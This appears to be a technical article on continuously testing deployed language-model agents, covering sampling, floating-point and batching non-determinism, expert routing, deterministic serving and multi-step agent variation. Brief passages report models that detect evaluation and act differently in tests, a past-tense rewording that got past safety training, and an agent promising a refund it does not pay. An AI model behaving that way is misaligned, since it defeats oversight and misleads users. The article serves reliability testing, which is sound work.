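# Continuous testing of deployed AI systems whose behaviour varies

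## What is tested, and why testing before release is not enough

Continuous testing of an AI system means checking its behaviour repeatedly while people are using it, as well as before release. Software companies have long rerun their tests after every change to a program and monitored the program after launch. Systems built on language models need more than this, because many of them can respond to the same request in different ways, and their behaviour can change after release even if the company that runs them does nothing.

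### The system under test

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, software picks the next token at random, weighted by these likelihoods, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers call this random choice sampling. Raising the temperature setting makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely token. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This design can add further variation.

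An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. The model calls a tool, such as a search of customer records, and software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task ends. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent by four parts: the prompt that holds its instructions, its tools, the language model with its version and settings, and the logic that controls the loop. Under this definition, replacing any of the four parts creates a different agent, and earlier test results describe only the old one.

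A trace is the full record of one run, with its inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and final result. Testers need traces because the final message may not reveal a failure. For example, an agent might tell a customer that £40 is on its way but pay out £400. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that all testing of agents should be based on traces, since many failures are visible nowhere else.

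An invented example will make the methods concrete. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy and issues the payment. The shop wrote the prompt, the tools and the control logic, but the model is a mixture-of-experts model that another company hosts on its own servers. The agent handles 20,000 sessions a day, a session being one customer's conversation from start to finish. Its invented results on an ordinary day look like this:

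| Outcome | Share of sessions | Sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly | 93% | 18,600 |
| Wrong refund amount | 2% | 400 |
| Other failure, such as refusing a refund that was due | 5% | 1,000 |

### Non-determinism, unpredictability and drift

Writers on AI often conflate these terms. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), for instance, uses "drift" for differences between runs, which most engineers would call non-determinism. The distinction matters in practice because a test that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

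**Non-determinism** means that the same request to the same system can produce different outputs. For example, a program might end every customer chat with one of three stock phrases, chosen at random. Two identical chats may end differently, but anyone who reads the code can tell that each phrase has a one-in-three chance of appearing in any future chat, and the program will behave the same way next year.

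**Unpredictability** means that people cannot say in advance how the system will behave on a new input, even if it repeats itself exactly on old ones. Suppose a neural network that labels photographs runs on one machine, with its internal numbers fixed and no random draws. Given the same photograph a thousand times, it produces the same label a thousand times. Still, nobody can work out beforehand whether it will label the next photograph of a cat correctly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives the cat example and likens such networks to the weather, which follows fixed laws but is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions. (The paper itself stops short of calling the networks unpredictable.)

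**Drift** is a change over time in the system, its inputs or its surroundings that alters its behaviour. For example, a short program that converts dollar refunds into euros can drift if it uses a table of exchange rates that the finance staff update each month. Its answers in February differ from those in January, even though on any one day it gives the same amount for the same request and anyone with the table can work out that amount in advance.

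Real agents tend to be non-deterministic, make mistakes and drift, all at once. Bhardwaj opens his paper with a scenario that he presents as typical, though it doesn't document a particular company. A customer-support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday. The model provider then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. The agent was non-deterministic and misdirected some tickets on both days. The drop in accuracy between them was drift, which the team learned of from customer complaints. Some systems change even without an update. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, notes that a system that learns while in use can change its behaviour under the same version number.

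An average score hides much of this variation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger could judge the risk before setting out. For two others, no simple rule about bends or fog fits the failures.

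The refund agent's 93% is open to the same doubt. The agent may always handle 93 out of 100 equally common kinds of request correctly and always fail on the other seven, or it may handle every kind correctly 93% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates these cases. The tester runs each task several times, takes its success rate *p*, computes (2*p* − 1)² and averages the result over all tasks. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first version of the refund agent would score 1, and the second about 0.74. The shop could fix the first by sending the seven failing kinds of request to its staff, but this would not work for the second, which fails equally often on every kind.

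Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in that study, so its scores are out of date, but its main lesson is still that a higher success rate does not by itself show that an agent has become more consistent.

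### What an ordinary software test assumes

An ordinary software test runs a program once on one input and compares the output with the one right answer. For example, a tester might expect a refund calculator to return £36 for a £40 order with a 10% restocking fee. In Bhardwaj's notation, the test checks that *f*(*x*) = *y*. If it passes, the tester also assumes that a second run would pass, that a £50 order would come out right, and that all this will hold until somebody edits the code. The test does not show any of these things, but they are reasonable assumptions for a refund calculator.

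One run is not enough to test a system whose behaviour varies. If the refund agent handles a certain request correctly 93% of the time, a single run will usually pass and sometimes fail, so one result is weak evidence of how reliable the agent is. Even ten runs have a 48% chance of showing no failure. Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code, and Bhardwaj cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Programmers usually treat flakiness as a fault and remove it, but variation is part of how an agent works. Bhardwaj therefore replaces the requirement that the output match one right answer with a requirement that the probability of its meeting a stated condition be at least some threshold. Two refund messages with different wording may both meet the condition.

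When a system is unpredictable, a test on one input may not show how it will handle similar ones. A calculator uses the same arithmetic for £40 and £50, so a tester who has checked one can skip the other. A language model may not treat similar inputs alike, so a pass on "I'd like to return the blue jacket" is weak evidence that it will pass on "jacket's blue, ordered green, money back pls". Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

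Drift can make a test result out of date. A pass in March shows only how the system behaved in March. Drift can also make the tester's expected output wrong. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, an answer that was right last week is now wrong, even though the agent has not changed.

Ordinary tests are still useful. The payment tool and the order database are conventional software, and the shop should test them as such. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a draft from the international standards bodies, starts from the existing standards for software testing and explains how to apply them to AI systems.

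### Testing, monitoring and assurance

Testers choose the inputs, so they can know the right answer beforehand, repeat a request a hundred times, and try rare or dangerous cases without waiting for a customer to submit them. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

Monitoring, in the narrow sense, means observing real use. The inputs are realistic because customers send them, but nobody has written down the right answers, and an error may have cost someone money before anyone sees it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a broader, formal definition in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the agency, defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, "such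 as tracking, evaluation, data collection, or information gathering". This includes tests that a company repeats on a live system. The narrow sense is more convenient when the question is who chose the inputs.

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim. The shop might claim that, during September, its agent paid the wrong amount in fewer than 3% of sessions on UK orders under £200. Test results and monitoring records are the evidence, and an argument has to connect them to the claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* sets out this structure of claim, argument and evidence, but it does not cover continuously managed services, such as a hosted model that its provider can update at any time.

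Vocabulary varies here too. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) describes the British government's scheme, in which "testing" covers the whole system, "evaluation" covers the model inside it, and the two together give assurance. A good result for the model does not show that the refund agent works, because the agent also has a prompt, tools and control logic.

### Why measurement has to continue after release

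Rao and colleagues give three reasons for measuring a system after deployment: to confirm that it works reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to find unexpected consequences when an organisation puts it into a new or changing setting. They regard tests before release as valuable but limited, because most are run in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. They add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and so may behave differently in a test than with customers. Their report draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many failures monitoring catches.

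The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also cites an experiment on models that developers had trained further to sound warm. These models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The experiment gives only limited support for monitoring after release, because researchers found the errors by testing for them, and a developer could have done the same before release. But it does give developers a reason not to rely on a general benchmark in place of tests of the intended use.

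More testing before launch would help the shop only up to a point. Suppose it runs 1,000 test sessions, which is as many as live customers will get through in 72 minutes. A fault that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the test, and will affect two customers a day after launch. Running ten or a hundred times as many tests would help with that fault, but it would do nothing about a model update the following month and little about a kind of request that no tester had imagined.

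Several parties share the work of testing. The model provider tests the model before release and monitors its own servers, but it cannot test the refund agent as a whole without the shop's tools and order records. The shop, as deployer, tests the assembled agent, monitors its sessions and is responsible for any claim it makes about the results. An outside assessor, such as an auditor or regulator, examines the evidence behind the claim and sometimes runs separate tests. Each party has only part of the information. Providers often keep their training data and internal test results to themselves, and they may not learn how people use a model unless the deployer tells them. Participants at NIST's workshops still listed who should do the monitoring as an open problem. For wrong refunds, the shop is fairly clearly the right party, since only it holds both the order and the record of what it paid.

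## Where variation arises inside the model and its servers

Part of the refund agent's non-determinism comes from sampling, which the shop can usually turn off. The rest comes from how the provider's servers do arithmetic and share their work among customers, and the shop has little control over that.

### Sampling

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. If *y*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, software gives that token the probability

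*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the agent has written "Your refund is" and there are only two possible continuations, "approved" with a logit of 2 and "pending" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, "approved" has a 73% chance. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 it has 62%. The formula does not work at zero, where the software simply takes the top token. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

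Even the random draws can be repeatable, because they come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If the provider lets the shop fix the seed, the draws will be the same each time at any temperature.

Bhardwaj's definition of an agent includes the model's settings. By that definition, if the live agent runs at a temperature of 0.7, a tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier results is testing a different agent.

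A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent the same multiple-choice questions ten times to five hosted models, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and it did not write exactly the same text all ten times for any of them. It was more consistent on puzzles about following directions, where it chose the same option every time on 99.6% of questions and repeated its text exactly on 46%. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

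The study's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70%, which is the difference between two ways of scoring the same ten runs. The first counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the second only if all ten did. Mixtral scored 75% on college mathematics by the first count and 3% by the second, but no single run had to score near either figure.

Atil and colleagues could not see inside the providers' servers, and wrote that they could only speculate about the cause. But when they ran Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the five models, on their own processors without the usual techniques for speeding it up, it gave identical outputs every time. This suggested that the variation came from how companies serve models to many users at once. The models in the study are now old, but *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, warns that commercial services still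 do not guarantee identical outputs at temperature zero.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and five copies of 0.004. If it starts from 1.00, the first step gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. The same happens at every later step, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.020, and then 1.02, which is the exact answer.

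The order of addition also changes totals on real processors, which work in binary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use and that holds between two and three significant decimal digits. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1.0 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1.0 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with more digits, both orders give the same total here, but order still changes some other sums.

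A language model computes every logit from long chains of such sums. The resulting differences are usually too small to change which token has the highest logit, but they can change it when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of the same model on the same question in which greedy decoding picked different words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

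### Why a busy server adds in a different order

Something other than rounding must make the order of addition differ between two identical requests. For years the usual explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, does thousands of calculations in parallel threads. If each thread adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish, which can differ from run to run. Yuan and colleagues repeat this explanation in the background section of their paper.

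The AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted that passage in September 2025 and argued that it misses the main cause. According to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, some GPU programs do add numbers in the order in which threads finish, but the computation that produces a model's next token typically includes none of them. The company multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would produce the same outputs both times.

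A live server almost never receives the same set of requests twice. To use its processors efficiently, it groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Batch size depends on the load, so a message processed with three others at 4 a.m. might be processed with two hundred at noon.

Batch size affects the order of addition because GPU programs, called kernels, divide work among the processor's cores differently for large and small batches. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their results. In the three-digit example, one core that starts from 1.00 and adds the five small numbers in turn gets 1.00. If two cores share the work, one might add 1.00 and two of the small numbers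 and get 1.00, while the other adds the remaining three and gets 0.012. Together they make 1.012, which rounds to 1.01.

A system is batch-invariant if the output for a request is the same, bit for bit, whichever other requests share its batch. Most servers with standard settings are not batch-invariant. Batch size can affect the output in several ways. For example, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that serving software uses it to choose between kernels for the same operation and to choose how several GPUs combine their partial results. In a long chat, the output can also depend on whether the server reuses its saved calculations from earlier turns or redoes them, because the two cases can group the additions differently.

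When two candidate tokens are nearly tied and the model picks a different one, the rest of the answer can change, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Later near-ties split them further. When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

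Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. In the refund agent, though, an early choice between "Let me check" and "I can confirm" could determine whether the agent looks up the restocking fee before paying.

Xin and colleagues measured how often such changes reach the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under three loads: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. They used greedy decoding and changed only the load.

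| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B (no separate experts) | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Average accuracy barely changed. For the first model, it stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A tester who tracked only average accuracy would have missed these changes. The mixture-of-experts model varied more, but the models also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot show how much of the extra variation came from the experts.

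The size of these effects depends on the number format. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of up to about 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding and repeated the experiment in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning.

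| Format | Bits for the fraction | AIME'24 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 points | 0.12 points |

The 9% figure, which other papers often quote, is the worst case in the study and comes from a test where each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test, the spread was about one point. Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. On MATH500, more than 90% of answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Models that reason at length varied more, probably because a longer answer gives more chances for a near-tie. None of these results depends on the thread explanation, because the researchers varied batch size and hardware.

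Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in FP32 doubles both the memory and the time it needs. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

The same study tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy on AIME'24, averaged over 16 runs, still varied between set-ups, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16. The researchers attribute this largely to rounding. That claim seems too strong, because the standard deviation was still 1.2 points in FP32, and with 64 runs FP32 varied more than BF16. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so much of the spread is probably due to chance in the sampling.

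### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models are now common enough that a tester should assume a hosted model may be one. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that, when they wrote, every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's public text leaderboard had this design.

Such a model has a router in many of its layers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, describe how the router in the Qwen3 models works, where *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches the layer:

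1. The router multiplies *x* by a table of learned weights *W*, which gives one score for each expert: *s* = *xW*.
2. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and ignores the others. This is the top-*k* step.
3. It turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts it kept.
4. Each of these experts processes the token, and the layer adds up their weighted results: *y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*).

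Some models apply softmax before top-*k*. This can change the weights but not the choice of experts, since softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

Nothing in these steps is random. Some designers add noise to the scores during training so that every expert gets some use, but they can switch it off afterwards. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a method that switches the noise off after training, partly to keep the other requests in a batch from affecting the result. Expert routing can still make a model's answers vary when requests compete for experts or when experts' scores are nearly tied.

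**Competition for experts.** If too many tokens go to one expert, the rest of the system has to wait for it. Some designs therefore limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the limit at *C* = *γN̄*, where *N̄* is the average number of tokens per expert and *γ* is a factor the designer chooses. For example, if a batch has 16 tokens and each goes to one of a layer's four experts, the average is four tokens per expert, and a *γ* of 1.25 gives a limit of five.

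Suppose that the word "jacket" in a customer's message scores highest for expert 3. Expert 3 processes the word if it has room in that batch, but if five tokens from other people's messages have already filled it, the layer drops "jacket" and no expert in that layer processes it. The answer the customer receives may therefore depend on other people's messages. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, explained that such a model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for each input in it.

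Competition for experts changes the calculation itself rather than how it is rounded, so more precise arithmetic would not help. Batch-invariant kernels would not be enough either. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input, and competition for experts breaks that condition.

Tokens compete for experts only in some designs. A server that doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process never needs to drop one. By contrast, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes deliberately making the choice of experts depend on the batch. Each token keeps its few best experts and fills its remaining places from those that other tokens in the batch are already using, which saves time because the server runs fewer experts. A shop that uses a hosted model would have to ask its provider whether it does anything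 like this.

**Near-ties.** The top-*k* step can turn a small rounding difference into a large change. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and keeps only the higher-scoring one. A's score is the sum from the rounding example, 1.00 plus five copies of 0.004, and B's score is 1.01 in any order of addition. A scores 1.02 and is kept if the server adds the small numbers first, but if the server starts from 1.00, A scores 1.00 and B is kept instead.

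Suppose expert A would output 0.80 for this token and expert B would output −0.30. A change of 0.02 in one score then changes the layer's output from 0.80 to −0.30, a difference of 1.10. If the layer had used both experts and weighted them by softmax, its output would have changed only from 0.253 to 0.247, about 200 times less than when it chose a single expert.

Real layers usually send each token to several experts, so a flip replaces only part of the result. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one system and to experts 2 and 8 in another. But a token passes through many layers, and a flip can happen at any of them.

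Ma and colleagues measured how often flips happen between two programs that run the same model, one for generating text and one for training. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the first program, then passed the same text through the second. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Token probabilities also differed between the programs, by more than twice as much as for a similar model without experts. Most of this extra difference disappeared when the researchers made the second program reuse the expert choices recorded from the first, which is good evidence that the flips caused it. But arithmetic varies more between two programs than between two runs on one server, so the 10% figure probably overstates what a customer of a hosted model would see.

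In 2023, people noticed that GPT-4 gave varying answers at temperature zero, and some conjectured at the time that competition for experts fully explained the variation. OpenAI had not published the model's design, but many outsiders believed that it was a mixture-of-experts model, and the passage by Puigcerver and colleagues described a mechanism.

Later work showed that the conjecture is not needed to explain the variation, though it did not disprove the conjecture for GPT-4. The Llama results show that models without separate experts also vary. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model, yet it gave 1,000 identical answers after Thinking Machines Lab replaced its kernels and left its routers in place. The routers in that model could amplify rounding differences but did not introduce variation themselves. Other users' requests can affect an answer,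 as the conjecture held, but ordinary arithmetic is enough to cause this.

### Routers between models and servers

Engineers also use "router" for software that sits in front of a service and decides which model or group of servers handles each request. This routing can cause larger differences in output than rounding does.

Suppose the refund agent's provider sends 80% of requests to a large model that handles 95% of them correctly, and 20% to a cheaper one that handles 85% correctly. The agent is then right 93% of the time. If the provider sends half of all requests to the cheaper model during a busy week, accuracy falls to 90%, although neither model has changed. A customer who sends the same message twice may also get answers from different models.

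Servers running the same model may use different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels make a model repeatable on one type of GPU but can still give different results on another. A provider that adds new GPUs alongside its old ones may therefore return different answers to the same request, depending on which GPU handles it. Servers can also have the wrong settings, as some of Anthropic's did in 2025 (see "Responding when behaviour changes").

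The shop cannot see most of this from outside, but it can limit the effect on its tests. If the provider reports which model version answered a request, the shop should save the version in the trace. *Belief-State Engine* used fixed model versions where the provider offered them, ran the methods it was comparing on the same day, and repeated each run with three different samples. If the shop wants to compare two prompts, it should likewise alternate between them, because testing one on Monday and the other on Thursday would mix up the effect of the prompt with any changes at the provider.

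### Deterministic serving

A provider can remove much of this variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines serving as deterministic if, with a fixed model and server configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws produce logits that are identical bit for bit, and identical tokens at every position both requests reach. Batch size, saved calculations and the order in which requests arrive must not affect the logits or tokens.

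Reproducing a model's answers does not require a temperature of zero. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds, and reproduced all of them exactly in different batches. Engineers can therefore recreate any particular answer while still using sampling to vary the agent's wording.

The main benefit of a deterministic server for testers is that they can replay a failure. Suppose the agent pays a customer £400 instead of £40. An engineer who reruns the conversation on an ordinary server may not see the error again. If the server is deterministic and the engineer has the trace, the seed and the recorded results of the tool calls, they can reproduce the failure, remove one sentence from the prompt, and see whether the error goes away. An outside assessor with access to the same set-up could also rerun the session to check the shop's account of it.

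Exact comparison also becomes possible. If the provider installs a software update that should not affect the model, it can run a few hundred saved requests before and after. A single different token proves, without statistics, that something changed. The method is less useful for changes meant to alter the answers, such as a new prompt, because a difference in wording does not show whether the answers got better or worse.

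Deterministic inference is slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab used one GPU to generate 1,000 short answers with Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the lab's first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single deterministic request to a batch could cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, because every request in it had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%.

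Researchers have found several ways to reduce the slowdown from deterministic serving. The LLM-42 system generates tokens with fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order, and redoes any that do not match. CoRun fills small batches with dummy entries so that the batch size stays the same while the model generates tokens. Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which of them the server uses. In their tests on two models, the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If that result holds for other models, the slowdown will no longer be a strong reason to avoid deterministic serving. However, Detent has to be tuned for the expected traffic and can become much slower if the traffic changes.

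As of late 2026, anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can turn on deterministic serving, because vLLM and SGLang are both freely available and have a mode for it. According to Qin and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training system for its V4 model. With a hosted service, the refund shop would depend on its provider to offer deterministic serving. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic serving as still largely confined to debugging and verification.

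Turning on the mode does not guarantee that it works. Qin and colleagues tested both programs by varying the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its use of saved calculations. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. The fourth passed when only the batch changed, but just 3 of 384 pairs of logits matched when the researchers compared text the model had written token by token with the same text processed all at once. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some tests of every kind. Comparing logits bit for bit is a strict standard, and many of these mismatches would not have changed a word. Still, a team that relies on exact replay should test it on its own model and hardware first.

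Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling and selected kernels meet their definition, given assumptions about the surrounding software. Vosti is slower than the standard settings of either program. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so a near-tie between experts always comes out the same way.

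These guarantees apply to a fixed model on a fixed set-up. Xin and colleagues note that their outputs match only within one deployment and configuration, so a model update or a different number of GPUs can change every answer. An agent's tools can also return different results between runs (see "Where variation arises in agents that act in many steps").

Deterministic serving also doesn't make the agent's behaviour predictable on new inputs. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong tokens every time. If the refund agent misreads "jacket's blue, ordered green, money back pls", a deterministic server will repeat the mistake for every customer who sends exactly that message in the same circumstances. The shop still can't predict what will happen if someone adds a comma. The comma changes the numbers inside the model, which may reverse a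 near-tie between two tokens or two experts. Li and Wicker found that small random changes to a router's input can alter its choice of experts, even though the router itself is deterministic.

Determinism can make a test look more reassuring than it should. On an ordinary server, a request that leads to a near-tie between tokens may pass on some runs and fail on others, which shows the tester that the agent is unreliable there. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, the same request may pass all of a hundred runs, but the last 99 add no information. The tester would learn more by sending a hundred different wordings of the request, or by changing the seed each time if the live agent uses sampling.

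## Where variation arises in agents that act in many steps

A deterministic server is sure to repeat an answer only if it receives the same text again. In an agent's session, much of that text comes from outside sources, such as an order database, policy documents and the customer. Any of these can differ between runs, so two runs that begin with the same message can give the model different text at later steps.

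### One refund session

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 jacket came in the wrong colour and asks for a refund. The shop normally keeps a 10% restocking fee, which would leave £36, but its policy waives the fee when the shop sent the wrong item. The right refund is therefore £40. Two runs of this session can diverge at seven points:

1. **Plan.** One run begins by looking up the order, and another by asking the customer which jacket they mean.
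2. **Tool choice.** The agent may search by order number or by email address, and the second search may find two jackets. Runs that call the same tools in the same order can still differ if one passes £36 to the payment tool and the other £40. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the sequence of tools and the values passed to them as separate layers of behaviour, and puts forward the hypothesis that the values vary much more.
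3. **Retrieved text.** The agent may search the policy for "restocking fee" or for "wrong colour", and perhaps only the second search finds the exception. The text may also be out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an old procedure, which the model presents as current and a technician accepts.
4. **Tool reply.** The order database may answer at once or, on a busy day, not in time.
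5. **Stored memory.** If the agent keeps notes on customers, one from last year might read "often disputes fees". Another run of that earlier session might not have produced the note, and it stays in the file after it stops being true.
6. **The customer's answer.** "Which colour did you order?" and "Did you choose blue?" may get different replies from the same person.
7. **Decision to stop.** The agent may promise the refund and end the session before paying it, or look up the same order again and again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes both kinds of failure, and links them to assumptions that an agent made early on and never checked.

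Many of these differences are harmless, since an agent can look up the order first or last and still pay £40. But they make sessions hard to replay. A tester can feed the agent recorded tool replies only until it makes a call that is not in the recording.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task often diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a programming agent at temperature zero that wrote the same first 93 tokens and then diverged, with drastically different outcomes. How early runs diverge depends on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), repeated runs had taken different actions by the second step on about half of the tasks for a Llama model, but on only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Tasks that took more steps also produced a greater variety of action sequences, but the number of steps may not be the cause, since harder tasks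 probably take more steps.

### Why multiplying step reliabilities misleads

Suppose a session has ten steps, and each succeeds 99.3% of the time, independently of the others. If the session succeeds only when every step does, its success rate is 0.993¹⁰, or about 93%, the same as the refund agent's. With twenty such steps it would be 87%. For 99% of ten-step sessions to succeed, the shop would need each step to work 99.9% of the time.

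This product rule assumes that one wrong step ruins the session and that steps fail independently. Neither assumption holds for real agents.

Agents can recover from some mistakes. If each of ten steps goes wrong 2% of the time, the product rule gives a session success rate of 82%. But if the agent notices and repairs 65% of its mistakes, only 0.7% of steps leave a lasting error, and 93% of sessions succeed.

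Recovery depends heavily on whether something alerts the agent to its mistake. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival game, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as the game's refusal to let them build on a certain site, but struggled when no error message prompted them. The refund agent would get such a message if it tried to pay more than the order was worth and the payment tool refused. It would get none if it paid £36 instead of £40, because the payment would go through.

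Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

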